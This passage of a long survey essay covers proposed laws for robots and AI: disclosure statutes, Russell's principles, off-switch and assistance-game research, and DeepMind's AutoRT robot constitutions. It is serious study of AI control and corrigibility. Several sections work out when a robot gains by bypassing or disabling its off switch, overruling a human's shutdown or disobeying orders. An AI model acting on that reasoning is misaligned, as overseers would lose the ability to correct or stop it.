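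Pasquale would like software engineers to have the same footing. If they could lose a licence for taking part in an especially bad scam, all the engineers in a company could tell their employer that neither they nor anyone else could do the work. He insists that the law has to impose this, since otherwise a company can replace one objector or dismiss fifty. McNamara and colleagues found that the ACM's code of ethics changed nobody's answers, perhaps because a programmer who breaks it faces few consequences.

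The arrangement depends on the professional, though. Pasquale mentions doctors who push a drug company's interests so hard that patients suffer. None of his four laws lets a machine refuse a doctor's order. If an exhausted doctor enters ten times the normal dose, a nurse or pharmacist may query it, but the laws do not require the infusion pump to stop, whereas Murphy and Woods's guarded motion would.

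### Where the machine does better

The complement law may protect established professions from competition. Professions have long defended their monopolies in the name of the public, and this law gives them a new argument. Pasquale does not protect every job. He accepts robotic meatcutters and mining robots but hesitates over robotic day care, and he asks whether the work is, or ought to be, a fulfilling vocation. His approach considers the worker and the child but not the price of the service. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer or lives hours from a clinic, the alternative to software may be no professional at all.

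In *Humanizing Automation*, a review of Pasquale's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wanted medical schools to stop training radiologists, because he expected software to outperform them within five years. Shneiderman sides with Pasquale, since radiologists do much more than search for tumours. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later, so Hinton was wrong about the jobs, though his prediction about the software was closer to correct.

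The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women who came for breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. For the rest, software scored the scans first, sent most of them to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 showed that the software group had 29% more cancers detected, 44% fewer readings and nearly the same rate of false alarms. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026 found that cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, because screening had missed them or they grew quickly, were no more common in the software group.

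The MASAI trial counts as a success under the law that technology should complement professionals, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. But it also removed nearly half of the reading work, and the law gives no way to decide whether dropping the second reader "replaced" her. The trial did not test software reading scans alone. If that turns out to be as good for low-risk scans, requiring a radiologist for each one will use money and time that other patients need.

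Professionals also need to stay skilled enough to disagree with an AI. *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers* (2018) asked what would happen to doctors' autonomy as medical decisions became more automated, and a 2025 Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* provides early, discouraging evidence. After four centres introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies, their doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed. If the effect is real, doctors could keep the authority to overrule the software but lose the skill to know when they should.

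Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for the complement law, since software can become more accurate than people. The argument from refusal is stronger because it does not depend on who reads scans best, but it covers far fewer tasks. A hospital's interests and a patient's can conflict over ending treatment, discharging someone early or choosing a cheaper drug, and someone with an independent duty should make those decisions. Their interests seldom conflict over reading routine mammograms.

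### When nobody foresaw what the system did

Laws for operators assume that an operator can be blamed, but Balkin pointed out in 2015 that blame can be hard to assign. Some harm from a new technology is always foreseeable, but the owner, the programmer and the retailer may each be unable to foresee the particular harm that occurs. Software passes through many hands, updates itself over the internet and may rewrite its own code. The traditional answer is to make people liable without fault, but Balkin thought this might stifle innovation and might not suit criminal law.

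He also predicted that people would stress a system's unpredictability when it does damage, but ignore that unpredictability when the system invents something they can own. That is a good reason to decide who is responsible before anyone knows which will happen.

Pasquale makes the original creator responsible for building in limits on how a system can change and a record of whatever influences it. Anyone who hacks or disables those limits becomes responsible for what the robot does. This works for a burglar who reprograms a security robot, but it is harder to apply to a company that downloads an openly published model and retrains it, as the licence allows. The company has hacked nothing, and the creator can no longer see or record what happens. The natural extension is to treat whoever makes the last substantial change as a creator, but Pasquale's rule does not do this.

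Jacob Turner, a British lawyer, took a different approach in *Robot Rules* (2019), where he discussed constraints that people could build into AI directly. He suggested five laws:

- identification, so that an AI makes its status clear
- explanation of at least some of its reasoning
- avoiding bias
- limits on the areas where AI may operate
- a kill switch that can safely interrupt a system, temporarily or for good

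Balkin and Pasquale concentrate on who owes duties to whom, while three of Turner's laws describe features that an inspector could look for in the machine. A kill switch is useful when nobody foresaw the problem. It does not settle who must pay afterwards, and like Etzioni's off switch, it leaves open who may press it.

### The disclosure rule becomes law

Turner's identification law is a disclosure rule, like Etzioni's and part of the British transparency principle. Pasquale's counterfeiting law goes further, because it also covers imitation of humans that is labeled. He considers it dishonest for a machine to act out feelings that he thinks require a body. His example in 2019 was Duplex, a Google assistant that phoned businesses to handle bookings without telling them they were talking to a computer. That year he accepted a human appearance only where the task made it "totally necessary",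 as with care robots or sex robots. In the book he saw little benefit in humanoid bodies even in hospitals.

Legislators have required disclosure but have mostly not restricted imitation of humans. California acted first, with a 2018 law that took effect in July 2019. It forbids using an undisclosed bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. In 2024, Utah required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks, and imposed a stricter duty on licensed occupations such as medicine. A year later it narrowed the stricter duty to high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade that could mislead a reasonable consumer.

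The EU's AI Act is broader. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, so a shop that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can be one. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, and the Commission's proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk systems did not change it. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

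The laws differ in what they cover. An operator might, for example, tell its chatbot to call itself Emma and never admit to being a machine. If Emma sells insurance, the order breaks the European, Maine and Utah rules, and also the California law if the deception is meant to bring about the sale. If Emma only collects opinions for a research institute, the European law still applies, but the California law does not, and Maine's and Utah's probably don't either. In all four places the duty falls on the people behind Emma, and no law requires the chatbot itself to refuse the order.

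Newer American laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California's, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, requires reminders every three hours for children, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A companion with a human face, a name and declarations of love can satisfy both laws by giving the required disclosures, but it would not satisfy Pasquale's rules.

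One state, Illinois, has enacted a rule close to his complement law. Since August 2025 it has prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, while allowing licensed therapists to use it for administrative and supporting work. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The attribution law has made less progress, because most disclosure rules require people to be told that they are dealing with a machine, but not who is responsible for it. Telephone calls are an exception. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an older law on automated calls, whose rules require the message to identify the business responsible.

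These rules do little against a criminal who uses a computer to pose as a distressed grandson on the telephone, because the criminal will not disclose it. Dariusz Jemielniak, a Polish management scholar, raised this concern in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2025, writing that deepfakes and AI disinformation go far beyond what Asimov worried about. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard institute where he is a faculty associate, gives his proposed addition to Asimov's three laws: "A robot or AI must not deceive a human by impersonating a human being."

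Jemielniak's wording again addresses the machine, which for once has a practical advantage. A fraudster who expects to escape a legal penalty still can't make a voice system pose as a human if it is built not to, though he may find one without the restriction. Asimov ranked his laws, but Jemielniak's addition has no stated place in the order. If it came after the Second Law, a robot would have to impersonate a human whenever somebody ordered it to and it foresaw no harm.

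Robin Sloan (2026), in *The fourth law*, a blog post about AI-written marketing emails, wondered whether a company such as Anthropic could train its models so thoroughly that they couldn't pretend to be anything but an AI. He recognized that this would be difficult because people constantly ask for help writing messages, which is very close to asking the model to write as a person. A condolence letter that a user requests, reads, edits and signs deceives hardly anyone. Ten thousand friendly emails that a system writes and sends in a salesman's name, with no human reading them first, look much more like impersonation, yet the model may receive nearly the same request in both cases.

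## Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, argued that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The executives and legislators who asked for off switches mostly assumed that a machine would let people use them. Asimov had to write self-preservation into his robots as the Third Law. On Russell's account, a coffee robot doesn't need such a rule, because if it plans well enough it will work out that it can't deliver the coffee once it is switched off.

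In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning completely. Elsewhere people leave things out of the objective, and a capable machine may sacrifice them. Russell (2022) compared this in *If We Succeed* to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third always has to undo the first two.

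He published three principles for a different kind of machine in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). An earlier wording had appeared in Scientific American in June 2016, and he presented the principles in *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), a TED talk filmed three months after the Asilomar meeting. They run as follows:

1. The machine has a single aim, "to maximize the realization of human preferences".
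2. At the start, it does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about this comes, in the end, from how people behave.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so it is much broader than "harm" in Asimov's First Law. The 2016 wording added that the machine has no purpose of its own, which rules out a self-preservation rule like Asimov's Third Law.

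Some reviewers doubted that Russell's principles were needed. Russell had imagined a robot that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in the *New York Times* that a machine could not have general intelligence without the common sense to avoid such a plan. Part of her reply has since held up, because any good language model can explain what is wrong with the plan. But a system can describe people's wishes accurately and still pursue something else, and Russell's first principle concerns what the machine pursues.

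### Principles for designers

Russell wrote the principles for AI developers and does not want them coded into robots as laws for the robots to consult. King (2020), reporting on a lecture, calls them "informal principles" that designers use during development.

Asimov's robot checks an order against a ranked list of laws, but a robot built on Russell's principles has no such list and no rule about orders. Its designers give it a range of guesses about what people want, a way to revise those guesses based on what people do, and a method for choosing the action that does best across the guesses that remain. It obeys an order, or lets someone switch it off, only if that calculation favors doing so.

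Russell's principles therefore fall between the two projects that Asimov's critics had separated. They apply to designers, as the British research councils' principles do, but they also require the machine to reason about what people want. The British drafters had removed obedience because they thought it implied a moral agent. Russell's robot doesn't need moral standing or responsibility, because it only has to estimate probabilities and act on them.

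The principles also don't cover who is liable when the robot guesses wrong, and they don't require anyone to adopt them. Russell was pessimistic about enforcement. He wrote that someone like the film villain Dr. Evil could "remove the safety catch" and pointed out that governments have not managed to stop malware either.

### What an order tells the machine

In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists commands among the kinds of behaviour that give evidence of preferences, along with choices, requests, permissions and even inaction. If a woman tells her robot to fetch a coffee, Asimov's robot must fetch one, as long as no human comes to harm. Russell's robot concludes that she would probably like a coffee at about the usual price. If the only café still open charges thirty dollars, her order is weak evidence that she wants one at that price, and the robot should ask her. In a talk described in Northeastern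 University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, Russell gave the example of a robot that finds an empty fridge and a cat, and ought to call the mother of the family before it cooks.

People's actions can be misleading evidence of what they want, because people make mistakes. A chess player who makes a losing move did not want to lose, but a machine that assumed all human actions were rational would conclude that he did. Russell therefore wants machines to model how people think, including where they go wrong. A machine may then refuse an order that does not reflect what the person wants, a ground for refusal that no earlier rule set contains.

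Clarke worried that robots under Asimov's expanded laws would become paternalistic, and a robot that claims to know its owner's wishes better than her own words express them seems to be an example. Russell answers that people also have preferences about their independence, so a well-designed machine would respect those preferences, sometimes by refusing to help so that people don't lose the ability to do things for themselves. This is a fair answer, but it gives the machine another reason to refuse. Russell expects the opposite failure to be more likely. He wrote that exertion is tiring and that people may design machines that are a little too helpful, until humanity can no longer manage without them.

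*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) raises a different problem, that "a mandate is not only an inferred preference". When a patient refuses an injection, she gives the nurse evidence of what she wants, but she also withdraws permission. Even a nurse who felt sure that she secretly wanted the injection would have no right to give it. Russell's principles treat the refusal only as evidence, which stronger evidence could outweigh. A machine following them might still stop because it had learned that most people strongly prefer to have their refusals respected, but the patient's protection would then depend on how well it had learned this. A rule requiring consent would protect her even if the machine misjudged what she wanted.

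### Assistance games

In 2016, Russell and his colleagues expressed the principles mathematically as a game between a human and a robot. They first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have and updates the probabilities as it watches her.

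The older name comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and learns how to behave. The inverse method works out which rewards would explain somebody's behaviour. In an assistance game, however, the person knows that the robot is there, so she may slow down to teach it or give an order to correct it. The robot can take this into account instead of assuming that her actions demonstrate the best way to do the job.

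Economists study a similar problem with employers and employees, but an employee has his own interests, which wages have to align with the employer's. Russell's robot has no interests of its own, so the only obstacle is that it doesn't know what people want. He reports that such a robot will also generally disturb as little as possible, because it doesn't know which features of the world people value.

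### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote and that appeared in conference proceedings in 2017, applied this to the switch. The robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount *u* to the human. She knows *u* and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

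- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *u*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off

A human who never makes mistakes will allow the action when *u* is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, *u* or 0, written max(*u*, 0). Whatever *u* turns out to be, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible:

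E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting. The right side is the value of the robot's best choice alone, which is to act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off otherwise. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan has a reason not to disable its off switch, because the human's decision gives it free information about whether *u* is above or below zero.

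Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting yields 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Letting a human who never errs decide first yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she blocks the action when it is worth −20.

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. If the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting then yields 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*, which is more than 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she errs more often, the robot does better by bypassing her.

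The cut-off depends heavily on how sure the robot is. Keeping the same payoffs and changing only the probability that the action is good gives these figures:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a flawless human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

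Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot certain of what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for that person's decision, and that the smallest chance of human error is enough to make it act alone. They think acting alone is sometimes right, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch.

A constant error rate underestimates people, who tend to get important decisions right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If such a person blocks the +10 action 12% of the time and allows the −20 action 2% of the time, waiting yields about 7.9, still more than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this pattern unrealistic too, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes.

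The human's decision also has to depend on what the robot's action is worth to her, or the robot has no reason to wait for it. If a bolt of lightning might switch the robot off, the robot learns nothing from it and has every reason to fit a lightning rod. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues had added a term to the robot's goal to make it accept shutdown, but at best this left the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

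Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making robots as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea cannot pick out an action worth proposing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its doubt matched the real uncertainty. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less helpful. The loss of helpfulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from, which suggests that the trade-off gets worse for general-purpose machines.

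The game also covers only part of what people want from a machine they can correct. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists four things Soares and colleagues asked for: a machine should tolerate people's attempts to change it or switch it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair its safety measures when they break, and remain correctable as it develops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem deals only with the first.

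### When disobedience pays

The off-switch game has a single decision, whereas Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a series of orders from a person to a robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They compared a robot that carries out every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person values each feature of an action. The second robot then does whatever scores best on that estimate, even if the person ordered something else.

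In Milli and colleagues' model, a person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order, mostly when the options are close in value. They proved that a robot that makes the best use of the evidence never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless her orders are perfect. It can infer her preferences from her earlier orders and recognize when a new order is a mistake.

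They also ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. At first the inferring robot mostly followed orders. As it learned, it disobeyed more, until it followed an order only when that order was the best choice for the person. People who gave worse orders gained more from the robot in the end, but more slowly, because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

All this assumes that the robot knows which features matter. A coffee robot's model might include taste and price but not caffeine, and take for granted that people like good taste and low prices. If a customer orders a decaf that costs more and tastes worse, no weighting of taste and price makes it the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings ordinary coffee. It does the same when she orders decaf again. In the simulations, a robot with missing features was less obedient than it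 should have been and could serve the person worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting damage.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test for this fault. A robot that estimates preferences by picking those that make the person's orders most likely should almost always follow the first order it receives. So the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations where features were missing, this robot did better than one that inferred preferences without the test, and it did equally well when none were missing.

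They concluded that people should eventually want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make robots "err on the side of obedience". This is because a person can stop giving an obedient robot bad orders, while a robot with a faulty model keeps overruling her until somebody repairs it. Their paper is a theoretical comparison with simulated people, but later researchers have taken up the subject with robots in mind. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for ethical disobedience, cites the paper.

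### When the robot's model of people is wrong

Missing features can also make the off switch fail. Ryan Carey showed this in 2018 with cases in which a programmer's error removes the robot's reason to follow a shutdown command. In the worked example, if the programmers forgot the feature that makes the action worth −20, every set of preferences the robot can consider puts the action at +10. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake, and by its own estimate it should stop her.

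This is the most serious objection, because an off switch is meant for cases where the designers got something wrong, and the theorem holds only if they got the important things right. Russell's side has a partial reply in *Human Compatible*, which asks designers to give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference, so that no amount of evidence can make the robot completely certain of a falsehood. That would rule out Carey's case in principle, but nobody knows how to list everything people might care about. A tiny probability also gives little protection when the person at the switch is fallible, as the 2% in the table shows. Carey preferred systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small component, which engineers could check separately, instead of on the whole model of human values.

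Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a related weakness in their own game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *u*. If the robot could find out about *u* some other way, such as by reading the human's diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide. This isn't a failure within the game, because a robot that learns the truth will do what the human wants. But if the robot misreads the diary, the human can no longer switch it off.

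### A robot that knows things the human does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, drops that assumption. It finds that a robot can do better by acting without deferring to the human, even when it shares her goals and she is perfectly rational.

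Their example is an assistant that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits only one of the two, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
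|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first but cannot describe the code. On version 1.0, running unknown code averages −1, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0 it averages +2, so she lets the code run. The four cases yield 0, 0, −1 and +5, an average of 1. Now suppose the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking. The older code yields +3 or −1, and the newer code yields 0 or +5, because she still blocks the crash. The average is 7/4. The assistant that serves her best therefore bypasses the switch half the time.

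If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run it only when it fitted, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So the designer's first remedy should be an assistant that explains its proposal fully before it waits. But they also found cases in which allowing only a little communication, or giving the human more information, led the best assistant to defer less.

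An expert system often can't convey everything it has observed in a form that a person has time to absorb. Asking also takes up people's time and can annoy them, and the original result assumes it has no such drawbacks. In the first worked example, the robot gained 2 points more by waiting than by acting. If a question sets the human back by more than 2 points in time and annoyance, the robot should stop asking. A robot that is 99% sure should stop once the loss exceeds 0.2 points.

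*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines both complications. The human and the machine each know something the other doesn't, and asking and overseeing both take effort. In the simplest off-switch case, the machine does best to ask only when its private information suggests trouble. The question then serves as a warning, and the human presses the switch. If the machine asked every time, she would learn nothing from the question, so she would either approve everything or shut down good proposals. Alarms that sound too often cause a similar problem. Selective asking also means that she sees only the cases the machine picks out for her.

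### Does the proof need a particular theory of choice?

The derivation compares averages, so it assumes a robot that maximises expected value. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2025 that a machine might not defer for two reasons. First, it might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected value never prefers to turn down free information, but some rival theories of rational choice allow it to. Second, even a machine that values learning might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

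The first point matters less in the simple game than it may seem. With a flawless human, waiting never leaves the robot worse off. It yields 10 when acting would yield 10, and 0 when acting would yield −20, so any sensible theory of choice recommends it. Theories can disagree when the human is fallible. With the figures above, a cautious robot that starts from the worst outcome and weights each possible improvement by the square of its probability would keep waiting until the human erred about 21% of the time, instead of 18%. Raising the robot's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the limit far more, from 18% to 2%. Other rules and payoffs could give larger differences, but in this example a designer should worry first about overconfidence.

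Neth's second point is harder to answer. People approve plans they later regret, and press switches in a panic. The robot needs an accurate estimate of how often people make such mistakes, and its model of people could be wrong about this too.

### Whose preferences?

The games above involve one human, but the first principle covers all of humanity, and Russell counts the step from one person to many among the open problems. With more people involved, one person's order is no longer enough to decide what the robot should do. If a man orders his household robot to trip up a neighbour, the order is good evidence of his own preferences, but the robot can refuse because the neighbour has preferences too. Under Asimov's First Law the robot would also refuse, because the law forbids harming humans.

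The harder cases involve no injury. In his talk at Northeastern University, Russell described robots that delay other people's flights to help their owners. A robot that cared only about its owner would do this whenever it could get away with it. A robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would not, but it might leave its owner's washing-up to help somebody in greater need, so nobody would buy it. Murphy and Woods would have settled this by people's roles, and Balkin by loyalty to the customer. Russell's principles give an owner no special claim, so any priority she gets needs a further argument about what is best for everybody.

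Economists and philosophers have long argued over the difficulties of adding up preferences. Russell mentions how to compare the strength of two people's wishes, what to do about people who want others to suffer, and how to treat goods such as status, which one person can have only if others don't. People also have a motive to exaggerate their wishes if they know a machine is adding them up. In 2020 Arnaud Fickinger, Russell and other colleagues showed one way to avoid this. If people have to do enough of the work themselves, what they choose to work on reveals what they want, because exaggerating would take effort.

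Preferences also change, and a machine can change them. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. A machine that aims to satisfy preferences could gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He thinks something like this may already have happened on social media, where software that maximises clicks can learn to make people more predictable. The Asilomar phrase "human-chosen objectives" has the same weakness, because people can sincerely choose an objective that a machine has led them to want.

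### Building machines that are unsure

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny examples, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. In 2025 a Berkeley group that included Russell introduced AssistanceZero, which combines the kind of planning that game-playing programs use with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and goals. They tested it in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures she has in mind. It outperformed assistants trained by more common methods, and in a test with people it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish.

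This is good evidence that machines can infer people's goals from their behaviour on a fairly large scale. It is little evidence about whether they would let people switch them off, because in Minecraft the assistant has no secret to keep and nothing to gain from resisting, and a misplaced block is easy to remove. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites both AssistanceZero and the off-switch game.

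Companies build language models differently, typically by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the kind they prefer. This partly follows Russell's third principle, since the evidence of what people want comes from their choices. But most of that evidence is collected before anyone uses the model, and its designers never assign a probability to each thing a user might want. Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games are the better method, because a machine that learns and acts in one process can decide to ask a question. They also cite work showing that people who see only part of what a system did may reward it for results that look good but have hidden flaws.

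Such a model therefore has no adjustable setting for uncertainty, and the inequality does not show how it will behave when someone tries to switch it off. Developers can instead train it to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a machine with a settled goal will treat human override as a loss, whatever the goal is. It calls a machine that is truly uncertain about its goal "the strongest available reply" to this argument. It also considers a mechanism, credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown makes deference a stable trait. On that view, the machine would accept being switched off because of its training, without needing to be uncertain about anything. This is closer to Asimov's built-in laws than to Russell's principles, and the result depends on whether the trait holds in situations that the training did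 not include.

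## Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

Developers can give a machine a rule by training it, or by writing the rule in plain English and showing it to the machine before every decision. For a long time, nobody could do the second. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists' 2009 objection to Asimov's laws, which was that the laws are in English, so "how the heck do you program that?" The European Parliament still had the same objection in 2017.

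Roboticists now use language models to plan what a robot does, so a developer can give the robot rules by listing them at the start of the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind call such a list a robot constitution. They took the idea from constitutional AI, a method Anthropic's researchers published in 2022, in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a similar document for a model outside robotics, *Claude's Constitution*, which it wrote mainly for Claude itself to read.

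### AutoRT

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, described the first of these systems in January 2024. Robots learn from recordings of many attempts at many tasks, and DeepMind had more robots than people to steer them. AutoRT lets the robots find their own tasks. Each has one arm, a mobile base and a camera on its head, and it repeats the same cycle:

1. It drives to a randomly chosen spot near some objects.
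2. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes what the camera sees and names five objects.
3. A language model receives the robot's role, the constitution and the description, and proposes tasks.
4. The language model then checks the proposals against the constitution. For each task it either chooses a way of carrying it out or rejects it and gives a reason.
5. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random. The robot attempts it alone, or a person steers the arm remotely.

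The constitution has four groups of rules:

- Foundational: the robot "may not injure a human being". It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first rule, and it must obey people unless that conflicts with either.
- Safety: it must not attempt tasks involving people, animals or other living things, and must not handle sharp or electrical objects.
- Embodiment: it must not lift anything heavier than a book or try anything that takes two arms.
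- Guidance: it should follow a human command if there is one.

The foundational rules are Asimov's with two changes. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause about inaction because their robots had limited agency. They also put self-protection above obedience because their robots were "currently more in need of protection from humans" than humans were from the robots. This order would have let Andrew refuse the bullies who told him to take himself apart. But a rescue robot could also refuse to enter a burning building, so the ranking suits a fleet in an office better than Murphy's robots.

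Most refusals come from the safety and embodiment rules and depend on the task, not on who asks. Murphy and Woods, by contrast, wanted a robot to weigh instructions by their source. In one test scene, the model rejected cutting a piece of paper with scissors because the rules forbid sharp objects. Without the rules, it passed the same task to a human operator. Because the requester's identity doesn't matter, an impostor gains nothing by claiming to be the boss, but someone with a good reason for an exception can't get one on the spot. Only a person who can edit the prompt can lift the rule. The guidance rule allows for a command such as "collect gardening tasks", but it offers no way to choose between two people who want different things.

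AutoRT ran for seven months in four office buildings. It used 53 robots, with more than 20 working at once at the peak, and recorded about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. One person supervised three to five robots, or up to eight if they stayed in one place. The trial was an easier test of the constitution than its size implies. In 73,293 of the attempts, the robot used a simple scripted routine for picking things up, which succeeded 21% of the time. Many of the objects were probably harmless, since the researchers scattered plastic toys and soda cans for the robots to pick up.

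Ahn and colleagues checked the filter on 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes. They judged 31 of these tasks unsafe or impossible. The filter caught 17 of them and wrongly rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all tasks for remote control, and the human operator rejected them.

A second test used five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. With no rules in the prompt, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe. With the rules, 35 of 50 were safe. A filter with the same rules left 30 tasks, 25 of them safe. The researchers also told the model to suggest nasty tasks, giving it examples such as twisting someone's hand. Of the 36 bad proposals that resulted, a filter without the constitution rejected 4 and a filter with it rejected 34. The samples are small, but the gap between 4 and 34 is too large to be luck, so the written rules changed what the model accepted.

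They did not make it reliable, and Ahn and colleagues never relied on them alone. Several safeguards work whether or not the model has understood a word:

- A robot pauses if the force on its joints passes a threshold.
- Anyone supervising can cut it off with a physical emergency stop button.
- At least one person keeps every robot in sight, unless a barrier surrounds the work area.
- Staff remove objects that are unsafe for a robot to handle.
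- Whoever steers an arm remotely first checks that the task makes sense.

Ahn and colleagues write that a prompt cannot guarantee that a language model follows it, and that some human supervision is therefore necessary.

### Rules from pictures

The AutoRT researchers wrote their rules by hand, so the rules cover only the hazards they thought of. Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover what they call semantic safety, the many common-sense constraints that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. They used models to describe possible hazards and write rules against them.

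The process starts with a real video frame of a robot or person doing something ordinary in a home or office. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then generates several contexts for the new image and, for each, writes instructions that would turn out well, instructions that would turn out badly, and rules to prevent the bad outcomes. Context matters because cutting the leg off a table is fine for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dishes. One of the resulting rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

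This produces thousands of rules, many of them near-duplicates. In the method that worked best, a language model considers each rule and adds it to the constitution only if no existing rule covers it and it creates no ethical conflict. In a further step, called auto-amending, the model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it can find no more such situations. When Sermanet and colleagues applied this step to Asimov's First Law, the model came up with the case of a robot that won't perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. They found that after ten rounds the rules tend to become general and wordy.

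Sermanet and colleagues also used injury reports that a US surveillance system collects from about 100 hospital emergency departments. They had Gemini turn the 2023 reports, 338,265 cases, into everyday scenes told by the person who got hurt. In one, a man slicing carrots has to decide about the guard on his slicer. The injury reports went into the test, and the method can also draw rules from them, but all the constitutions of real-world rules that the researchers tested came from the pictures.

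### The ASIMOV benchmark

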